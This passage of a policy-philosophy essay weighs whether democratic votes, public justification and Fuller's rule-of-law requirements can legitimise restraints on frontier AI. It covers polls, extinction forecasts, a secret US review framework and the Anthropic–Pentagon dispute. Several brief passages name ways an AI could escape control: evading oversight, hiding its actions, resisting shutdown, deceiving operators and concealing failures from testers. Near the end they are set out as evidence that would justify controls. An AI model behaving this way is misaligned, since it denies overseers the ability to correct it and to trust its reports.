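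Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same danger. They worry that a few researchers, mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and well funded by billionaires, have too much influence over which risks the rest of humanity takes. They also expect governments to use the fear of extinction to justify emergency powers. After the invention of nuclear weapons, the United States gave the president sole power to launch them. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster.

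Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for deciding about these risks democratically. The future of the species belongs to everyone, so excluding anyone's view of it needs a compelling argument. Groups whose members think differently can solve problems better than groups of similar experts. And voters who might die in a catastrophe are likely to stop leaders from risking their lives. They also point out that democracies prevent famines and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures.

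Most of this evidence compares democracies with existing dictatorships, and Porter and Gibbons accept that democracies do better. They ask instead about untried liberal systems without equal votes, which evidence about famines cannot rule out. The two papers therefore differ mainly over who bears the burden of proof. It should fall on those who want to take votes away, because they would impose a definite loss for a speculative gain in safety.

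They are fairly close on one reform, though. Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary people who hear evidence and deliberate. Porter and Gibbons suspect that randomly chosen bodies with expert advice would do more than most other reforms to reduce voters' ignorance, although they think a body that screened out the most ignorant might do better still.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 and 1977

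Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already tried something similar with research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory there for this research. Some scientists, including a few at Harvard, feared that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing in June. On 7 July the city council asked for a three-month halt to experiments that needed either of the two highest levels of containment, and later extended the halt. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complied.

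The city also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a panel of eight residents. Its chair owned a heating-oil business, and the other members included a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor and a philosopher of science. None of the eight did recombinant DNA research. They spent months questioning scientists from both sides and held a mock trial.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the new federal guidelines, with some local additions. Labs would have to train their staff, monitor their health and run extra checks on the organisms they used. Their safety committees would include a member of the public, and a city committee would oversee the work. On 7 February the council put these recommendations into an ordinance, the first American local law on the subject. Cambridge extended its rules to commercial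 work in 1981 and later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The ordinance evidently didn't prevent this growth, though the presence of Harvard and MIT probably explains more of it.

The board only gave advice. On Waldron's or Christiano's view, the rules bound Harvard because an elected council adopted them. For Estlund, the board is some evidence that lay people can do better than chance on a technical question if they have time and the chance to cross-examine experts. Porter and Gibbons could answer that ordinary voters have neither. The board also had an easier job than an AI board would have, because federal scientists had already written detailed guidelines and it had to judge only experiments in its own city. A model trained in one city can break into a hospital's computers in another.

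### What polls on AI can show

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. A person can think this and still oppose a ban.

Public support for AI rules depends on how the question is asked. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, and found that 97 percent wanted some rules for AI safety and security. When asked to choose between keeping such rules, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, 80 percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Support was 17 points lower when the question mentioned slower development, but still very high.

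The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for outright prohibition, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults in late September and early October 2025. Sixty-four percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Because that figure includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe, it doesn't show how many want a permanent ban.

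A comparison of two polls from 2023 comes closer to testing the effect of wording. The polling company YouGov found that between 58 and 61 percent of Americans supported a six-month pause on some AI research, depending on how it phrased the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then asked 2,444 adults about a pause in more neutral terms and estimated support at 51 percent, with 25 percent opposed. Different samples may explain part of the gap. Supporters outnumbered opponents in both polls, but a legislator who thinks a pause needs 55 percent public support would find enough in YouGov's results and too little in Rethink Priorities' estimate.

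These polls are evidence of perceived legitimacy, but they don't give anyone authority. The pollster picks the question, respondents may never have heard the opposing arguments, and no one is bound by the result. If 64 percent of a sample say a lab should stop training and it continues, it hasn't disobeyed anyone. On Waldron's view, though, the lab would have a duty to stop if a legislature passed a pause with 51 percent of its votes, whatever the polls showed.

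### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and people from opposite ends of American politics. The statement is one sentence long and does not specify who would measure either condition.

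The demand for scientific consensus fits best with theories that judge a rule by its results. Mill and Feinberg would want to know how likely a catastrophe is before allowing a dangerous activity, and scientists are well placed to estimate that. Estlund could accept this too, as long as scientists only report on the danger. But a consensus requirement also gives scientists a veto. If a quarter of them remained unconvinced, they could keep the prohibition in place against the wishes of nearly everyone else, and expertise alone would not give them the right to do that. A legislature could solve the problem by writing the condition into law and keeping the power to repeal it, so that the veto lasts only as long as the voters' representatives want.

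Waldron and Christiano would support the demand for public buy-in if it meant a vote by an elected legislature or a referendum, not just a favourable poll. They might also ask why lifting the prohibition needs "strong" support when the statement sets no such test for imposing it. If "strong" means two-thirds, 34 percent of the public could keep the ban in place. The campaigners could answer that a mistaken ban can be lifted later, while a superintelligence that escaped control might be impossible to stop. A majority would still have to accept this argument about risk before it could bind anyone.

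The two conditions resemble Estlund's mixture of good judgment and general acceptability, though he applies it to procedures and the statement applies it to a single decision. Each condition excludes a case the other would allow. The public might want a machine that would kill them, and scientists might agree that a machine was perfectly controllable when most people did not want to live in a world with it.

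### Children, future people and foreigners

Waldron's answer to a citizen who lost the vote is that she had an equal say. This answer doesn't work for children. He notes that every democracy excludes them from voting, although its decisions affect them, to secure some maturity of judgment. Most children will eventually get a vote, and their parents have one now, but people born in 2100 will never have a say in what Congress decides this year.

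Reformers have proposed giving younger voters' ballots more weight, reserving seats for young legislators, or appointing an ombudsman to speak for future generations. Porter and Gibbons point out that weighted votes and reserved seats break the rule of equal political liberty. They add that caring about the future doesn't make anyone well informed about it. An ombudsman leaves votes equal but speaks for people not yet born and has no way to find out whether they agree.

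A democratic vote justifies a restraint on AI better than it justifies the risk of having no restraint. Developers and their potential customers can vote on a law that would stop development. If Congress instead allows a model that could cause a catastrophe decades from now, many of the possible victims will have had no vote. Congress then owes them a justification based on the content of its decision, such as good evidence that the danger is small. The same is true of a ban that deprives future patients of a cure, although a later legislature can reverse a ban but not an extinction.

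Foreigners also live with the risks that American labs create. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that a state coerces the people its borders keep out, so they should have a say in its border policy. Someone in Kenya whose hospital depends on software that an American model could attack might claim a similar say in American AI law, regardless of whether that law may bind developers abroad. Congress can't settle such a claim by a vote, because it would first have to decide whether Kenyans could take part.

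## The view that restraint must be justified to everyone it binds

Even when everyone has an equal vote, the majority can impose a law without giving the losers a reason they could accept. Suppose most legislators vote to ban large AI models because their religion teaches that only God may create minds. The engineers who lose their jobs had the same vote as everyone else, but many liberals would say the ban still wrongs them, because the state is using force based on a belief they have no reason to share.

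The missing requirement is public justification, meaning that coercion must rest on reasons all reasonable citizens could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places this idea between two more familiar standards, consent and truth. A law can be publicly justified without actual consent, which Simmons demanded and few people have ever given. But truth isn't enough, since the legislators' religion could be true and still not justify a law.

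### Rawls on shared reasons and settled science

Under John Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, political power is legitimate only when its holders follow a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens "can endorse in the light of their common human reason". Rawls thought that people who reason freely will normally keep disagreeing about religion and morality, as Gaus's essay *Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* explains. Citizens therefore have to argue from political values they share, such as equal liberty, and from facts they can all check.

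For those facts, Rawls allowed appeals to common sense and to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". The toxicity of nerve agent clearly qualifies, but the claim that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone doesn't, at least for now. In *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason*, Jønch-Clausen and Kappel (2016) point out that Rawls never explained how much dissent makes a conclusion controversial, and they conclude that his theory can't justify the rule at all. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* defends a looser test, under which a scientific reason can count if people can assess it by common standards, even if it doesn't persuade them. An argument for AI risk that sets out its steps might pass this test, but a probability given without any reasoning would not.

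Rawls also meant his limits mainly for constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. A legislature under an acceptable constitution could probably pass an ordinary licensing law on disputed evidence, just as it sets pension ages on disputed forecasts. But the Sanders and Casar bill could imprison people for up to 20 years for research they consider harmless. That is closer to a matter of basic liberty, so a Rawlsian could reasonably hold the bill to the stricter standard.

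Even if legislators avoid the scientific dispute by citing scientists' opinions, which anyone can check, they still need a view about how cautious to be when experts disagree, and reasonable people differ about that too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Legislators could not conclude from the experts' worry alone that the state should stop that development.

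### Gaus and the default of liberty

In *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State* (2010), the American philosopher Gerald Gaus applies the requirement to laws in general. He argues that respect for people as free and equal requires the state to justify its coercive laws to every member of the public. If it can't justify a law to someone, people are by default free to carry on as before.

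Gaus is more permissive than Rawls's followers in one respect, because he doesn't require everyone to accept a law for the same reason. If a law requires labs to guard their model weights against theft, one citizen might accept it because it hinders foreign spies, another because it protects hospitals from hackers, and a shareholder because it protects the company's property.

The theory is demanding because a law is justified only if each member of the public, reasoning sensibly from their own values, would prefer it to the default of having no law on the matter. Here is how three citizens might rank four policies on AI.

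| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Incident reporting | No rule | Review before release | Pause |
| Hospital director | Review before release | Incident reporting | No rule | Pause |
| Worried parent | Pause | Review before release | Incident reporting | No rule |

All three prefer incident reporting to no rule, so the state may require it. The developer prefers no rule to a review, so the state may not require one, even though the other two rank it first or second. The person who wants the least regulation therefore has the most influence. Gaus accepted that his approach tilts towards classical liberalism, which favours a limited state, though he thought it compatible with other liberal views.

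### Narayanan and Kapoor on forecasts of extinction

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that systematically sets out the case against AI extinction risk. The fullest attempt to apply public justification to that risk is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their principle is closer to Gaus's than to Rawls's because it covers all restrictive policies, not just constitutional matters. They think the state owes people an especially good explanation when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. A ban on releasing model weights publicly, for example, would mostly hurt people who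 build on free models.

The investor Marc Andreessen makes a more sweeping objection. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs it, claims that AI will destroy humanity are unfalsifiable and therefore not science. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a basis for these particular probability estimates that would convince a sceptic, but they don't object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event.

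An insurer can justify its estimate of your chance of a car crash by pointing to a reference class of thousands of similar drivers. No past events are similar enough to losing control of a superintelligent machine to serve as a reference class for it. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid kill off a civilisation either, but they have a theory for estimating the risk. They know how often small asteroids hit the Earth, can extrapolate to large ones, and can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would ruin world agriculture. We have no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when AI will match humans by guessing how much computing the brain does, but even a correct date wouldn't show whether people would lose control.

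That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, and three-quarters gave 1 percent or less.

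Averaging the guesses doesn't remove a bias that the guessers share. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that these researchers also exaggerate its dangers. The two also criticize AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, partly because those who reply may differ from those who don't. The surveys' organizer defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

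### Why a good record may hide exaggerated fears

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, to challenge the idea that a forecaster should be trusted because of a good record on other questions. F always states the true probability of an event. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so G gives a one-in-a-million disaster a 1 percent chance.

Forecasters score better the more probability they gave to what happened. When the one-in-a-million disaster doesn't happen, F and G score almost the same, because F had given 99.9999 percent to no disaster and G had given it 99 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, F and G differ on only about 1 forecast in 100, and luck on the other 99 hides the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of outscoring G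 under a common scoring rule based on logarithms. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, F would need around a trillion.

The logarithmic rule also penalizes mistakes unequally. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while one who sets the probability too high loses very little. Someone whose estimate ranges from 0.01 to 1 percent therefore has a reason to report a figure near the top of that range.

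But these enormous numbers depend on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. If we scored G only on independent one-in-a-million events, 300 would be enough to raise serious doubts, because if each really had a 1 percent chance, there would be only about a 5 percent chance that none happened. So we can detect exaggeration wherever there are hundreds of comparable rare events. AI extinction does not belong to such a group. This is the reference class problem again, and the thought experiment adds little to it.

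The tournament's results give Narayanan and Kapoor better support. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled, and people's accuracy on them had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. But the same results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses these numbers should prefer the superforecasters'. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it more.

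### Forecasts from 2026

The institute has since asked a new panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 10 percent if AI matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. These numbers are not comparable with the 3 percent from 2022, because a catastrophe on this scale could leave most people alive.

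Individual researchers have given higher figures for worse outcomes. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives estimates of doom as high as 99.99 percent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton offered 10 to 20 percent, and added that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

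In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific although no data support it. That is a fair criticism of the number, but it doesn't show that the researchers' worry is baseless, since people who work with these models every day may notice danger well before they can measure it.

### Uncertainty and vague words

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, and they say restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high.

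Another reader responded to their claim that nobody should believe a forecast of an 80 percent chance of aliens landing unless the forecaster had evidence. If a ship full of giant aliens did land, the reader wrote, nobody would have data on the danger, yet people would expect the government to keep the aliens away from the public until it understood them better. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument in international law, that unsettled science can itself be a ground for precautionary regulation of AI.

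Refusing to use numbers also has a drawback, because officials still have to decide and will describe the risk in vaguer words instead. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist while estimating a 15 percent chance of doom. They would reserve "techno-optimist" for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. But people could see how differently Khan was using the term only because she gave a number.

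Numbers are most useful when forecasters show how they reached them. One reader of the newsletter broke an AI takeover into five steps and gave them chances of 95, 65, 20, 50 and 15 percent, each assuming the earlier steps had happened. The product is a little under 1 percent. Someone else might put the third step, a failure to give powerful AI acceptable goals, at 60 percent, and the last, that no friendly AI stops the takeover, at 50 percent. With the other three estimates unchanged, the result is about 9 percent. Neither figure is reliable, but the two people now know which steps to argue about. A legislature could require any agency that relied on a forecast to show its reasoning in this way.

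### Whether inaction is neutral

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because those people are asking the state to limit freedom. This assumes that leaving the labs alone imposes nothing on anyone. In September 2026 a departing Anthropic employee accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Reasonable people can reject an assurance that the danger is negligible, just as they can reject a forecast of doom. If the labs carry on, people who reject the assurance must still bear the risk.

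A government that permits a training run also uses force to protect it. If the worried parent walks into a data centre and switches off the machines, the police will arrest her. A follower of Gaus could object that a lab isn't the state, and that a government which does nothing coerces nobody, but trespass law is coercive, so by Gaus's own standard the state must justify it to her too. She surely has good reason to accept trespass law in general, since it protects her home, but it doesn't follow that she must accept its protection for a machine she reasonably thinks may kill her children.

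Gaus often supported his default with an example from the philosopher Stanley Benn. Alan is sitting on a public beach, splitting pebbles. Betty may ask him why, but he doesn't owe her a justification, whereas she owes him one if she handcuffs him to make him stop. *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty* objects that the example favors liberty by leaving out every other concern. An example in which only safety mattered would support a presumption of safety in the same way.

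Alan's pebbles also threaten nobody. If splinters were flying towards other people's faces, Betty could tell him to stop without first proving that one would hit an eye. In *Final Words (for now) on Liberalism, Reason, and Authority* (Cato Unbound, 2011), the libertarian philosopher Eric Mack argues that people may resist an attack without justifying their resistance in terms of the attacker's own values. Likewise, the parent need not show the developer that a safety rule serves the developer's aims. But she must still show that the developer is endangering her, which is what they disagree about.

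The choice of default can determine the outcome, even if everyone's values and beliefs stay the same. In the table, when the default is no rule, the developer can veto everything stricter than incident reporting. If the default were a pause, and it could be replaced only by something everyone considered better, the parent could veto every alternative and the pause would stay.

So Gaus's default still holds for AI that nobody has serious reason to fear, such as an app that translates menus. But it can't settle whether to restrict the most advanced models, because people dispute whether a training run is an exercise of liberty or a danger to others. Reversing the default would be no better, since anyone could then block a phone mast just by fearing it. It would be fairer to hold claims of danger and claims of safety to the same standard of evidence.

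Claims about benefits should meet that standard too. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* link rapid progress to a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Anyone who rejects extinction forecasts as guesswork can't rely on this forecast to show what people would lose from a pause.

In *On justificatory liberalism*, Steven Wall (2010) defends a first-person kind of justification, in which people rely on the reasons they themselves judge to be sound rather than on reasons that everyone can accept. Legislators convinced of the danger could then act on it. But legislators who think only God may create minds could also base laws on that belief, and public justification was supposed to rule out laws of that kind.

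### Controls that need no forecast of extinction

Much AI regulation doesn't depend on this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and incident reporting is a good example. After the break-ins that several labs have acknowledged, anyone who runs a computer network has reason to want to know how they happened. Reporting takes some of a developer's time and may embarrass the company, but it doesn't stop anyone from building anything.

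Smaller disasters are also easier to forecast, because forecasters have yearly figures to work from. For example, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Most expected the cause to be a cyberattack or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. The superforecasters gave the higher figure on this question, whereas the superforecasters of 2022 had been far less worried than the experts about extinction.

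Evidence of this kind can support security rules for model weights, liability for damage, and a short test of whether a new model can break into a hospital's computers. Under Gaus's test a developer could still object to the last of these, but it's hard to see how the objection could be reasonable if earlier models had broken into hospitals' computers.

The Sanders and Casar bill contains controls of both kinds. Its restrictions on AI that can hack computers or help design biological weapons address harms that people already understand, although a total ban may still be excessive. But its ban on AI that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research depends on a forecast of what the resulting systems would do, because faster research hurts nobody by itself. The open-ended pause and the ban on superintelligence also depend on forecasts. Casar's "skinny bill" on self-improving AI would keep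 one of the parts hardest to justify to a sceptic.

### What evidence could justify stronger controls

The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the AI systems then available could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios lists the abilities they would have to improve greatly, including long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Sceptics would have much weaker grounds for calling the danger speculative if testers acceptable to both sides showed that a model could do these things together, outside a staged exercise, and that its developer had tried and failed to fix it. A theory that repeatedly and correctly predicted which models would misbehave would be even stronger evidence.

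People are more likely to accept such evidence if they agree in advance on what would count. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how hypothetical test results would change their forecasts about AI. A legislature could set such terms in public by writing into law which test results would trigger a pause. A developer who had accepted the test beforehand could hardly dismiss the result if its model failed.

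Some disagreement would remain. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 22 participants, in which the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, close the gap by only about one percentage point. That average covers every possible answer, so a dramatic test result might move people further. Public justification can only require evidence that a sceptic would need a good reason to reject, because no evidence would ever convince every actual sceptic.

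Incident reporting could supply some of this evidence. Astronomers estimate the danger from large asteroids partly by counting small ones, and a national record of AI systems that deceived their operators or resisted shutdown would show whether such failures were becoming more common or more serious. The comparison is imperfect because large and small asteroids obey the same physics, while a more capable model might fail in a new way or learn to hide its failures. Fewer reports might therefore mean that models were safer or that they were better at avoiding detection. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to act on.

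## The view that a rule is only as just as its administration

Even if a legislature passes a sensible AI testing law based on evidence that no reasonable sceptic could reject, officials can wrong a developer in how they administer it. They might keep the pass mark secret, raise it after the test, or reject the developer's model while approving a rival's with the same score.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that a government which behaves like this badly enough is no longer making law at all. In *The Morality of Law* (1964) he told the story of Rex, a king who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight different ways. Fuller drew a requirement from each failure:

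1. The government must act through general rules. An inspector who closes restaurants according to mood has no rule to apply.
2. It must publish them. Drivers can't keep to a speed limit that appears on no sign.
3. They must apply to the future. A fine for selling a toy in May, under a ban passed in June, punishes someone who broke no law.
4. They must be clear. "Drive nicely" tells a motorist very little.
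5. They must not contradict one another. A shop can't both keep its customers' records for five years and delete them after one.
6. People must be able to comply. No farmer can obey an order to make it rain.
7. They must not change too often. A builder can't follow a code that is different every week.
8. Officials must stick to them. A parking ban means little if wardens ticket only their enemies' cars.

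Fuller didn't expect any government to meet all eight requirements perfectly, and he thought a government sometimes has to depart from one. He imagined a law that made marriages void without an official stamp, and then the machine that printed the stamps broke down. A later law validating those marriages would be welcome even though it was retroactive. But he thought that if a government failed completely on any of the eight, people would have no law to obey, since nobody can have a duty to follow a rule that the government has hidden from them.

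John Rawls's idea of formal justice, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), overlaps with the last requirement. Officials meet Rawls's standard when they apply a rule consistently and treat like cases alike, whatever the rule's content. Rawls conceded that judges could apply the laws of a slave society this way. He thought consistency was often valuable even under unjust laws, because people who know what the rules require can try to protect themselves.

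### Hart's poisoner

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that a wicked regime could meet all eight of Fuller's requirements. It could publish a clear, stable law barring an ethnic group from universities, and its officials could follow that law exactly. In a 1965 review, Hart compared the requirements to the principles of poisoning. A competent poisoner avoids poisons that make the victim vomit, but nobody would call that a moral principle.

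Fuller replied in the 1969 edition of his book that Hart treated law as a one-way use of power, like a manager's instructions to staff. In Fuller's view, a government that makes law also assures citizens that it will judge them by the rules it has announced. In doing so, it treats them as responsible people who can understand and follow rules. He also thought that wicked governments tend to break the requirements. South Africa's racial laws, for example, made people's rights depend on races that nobody could define clearly.

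Hart was right that Fuller's eight requirements don't guarantee good content. A ban on a harmless AI model could meet all eight and still be unjust. But Fuller saw that a secret or arbitrary ban does its victims a further harm, because a developer who can read a bad rule can plan around it, challenge it in court or campaign against it. Bad administration can therefore make a rule unjust even when its content is good.

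### The American framework for frontier models

The United States reviews some of its most advanced, or "frontier", AI models under rules that the public can't read. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order behind them, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Under section 3(c), these provisions can't be read as authorising a compulsory licence.

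The 30 days cover only the time before the trusted partners get the model. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have it before the public does.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department had never before used this power to control access to a model, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by an advocacy group suing the government. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a wider launch in July.

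Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in the title of an October 2026 Lawfare article. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, stresses how much about the system's coverage is still unknown. In the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step created a licence, but that a company that has just watched a rival lose its products will treat the next request as an order.

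OpenAI's behaviour fits this account, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". But nobody knows what would have happened if the company had refused. "De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July. Whether it also describes the later framework depends on what would happen to a company that declined a review.

Officials finished the framework by 1 August and went through it with invited companies on 4 August, but they refused to publish it. Protect Democracy sued for the text on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports. The records include the seven-page framework, the messages identifying the trusted partners, and the one document the government cites on its legal authority. The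 government argued that disclosing the classified material could cause "grave damage to national security". The text was still secret in early November.

### Fuller's requirements applied to the framework

The framework does better on generality than the June directive, which singled out one company's models. The framework has a general category of covered models, though officials must decide case by case which models belong to it.

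It fails on publication, at least for everyone outside the room on 4 August. There are good reasons to hide some details, since a developer who knew the exact test could train a model to pass it without making the model safer. But a hacker would learn nothing useful from how long a review takes or how to contest a result. Protect Democracy also points out that the order called for classifying only the testing method.

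The framework applies to future models, because they are reviewed before release. The June directive cut off access to models that people were already using. This disrupted plans that customers had made when access was lawful, but it wasn't retroactive punishment, since nobody was penalized for the earlier release.

Clarity is a weak point. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing sources, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. The order also doesn't define "trusted partner".

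The order disclaimed compulsory approval, and ten days later the directive stopped two models. The two look contradictory but may be legally consistent, because section 3(c) limits only its own section and section 5(a) leaves agencies' other powers alone. That distinction would have been little help to a company trying to work out whether it was free to release a model.

Most large labs could comply with a 30-day review. The framework reportedly also requires high-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on which employees may use the model while officials examine it, which would be harder for a small firm to meet. Complying with the June directive was also possible, but 90 minutes was not realistically enough time to ask a judge for help.

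Between early June and the end of July, the government moved from a promise of voluntary review to export controls, then to access for selected partners, then to approval of individual launches, and finally to a written framework. In June, Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

Outsiders can't check the last requirement, that officials follow the text, because they can't read the text. A company that thought officials had broken the framework couldn't rely on the order in court, because section 5(c) creates no enforceable rights. Secrecy also makes formal justice impossible to check. Anthropic got a 90-minute directive while OpenAI got a request, and without published reasons outsiders can't tell whether differences between their models justified the different treatment.

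Officials could reasonably defend their first few weeks by saying they had to improvise in June, when a model with unusual hacking ability had just appeared. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the need to improvise is a weak defence of secrecy in the autumn, because the government had a finished text by then.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

In another dispute, the government plainly had the power it used, but its purpose in using it is in question. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms barred their use for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company to accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

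The next day the government began cutting ties with the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military. The department's stated reason was that using Claude in its systems created a significant risk to national security.

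The designation rested on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in the California case. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, denied it a prior hearing and violated the statute at issue. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security" is "not a blank check to punish and ..." (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), though she accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers.

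On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the department under the other statute, a 2018 law on procurement security. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continuing to use Claude posed a risk the law covers. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers "any person", a difference that may matter.

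On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

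French administrative law calls the use of a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for *détournement de pouvoir*. A council with the power to close unsafe restaurants misuses it by closing one because the owner supports the opposition, even if the kitchen has a faulty fridge. Congress let the department exclude suppliers to prevent sabotage or manipulation of its systems, so the department misused that power if it excluded a supplier for some other purpose.

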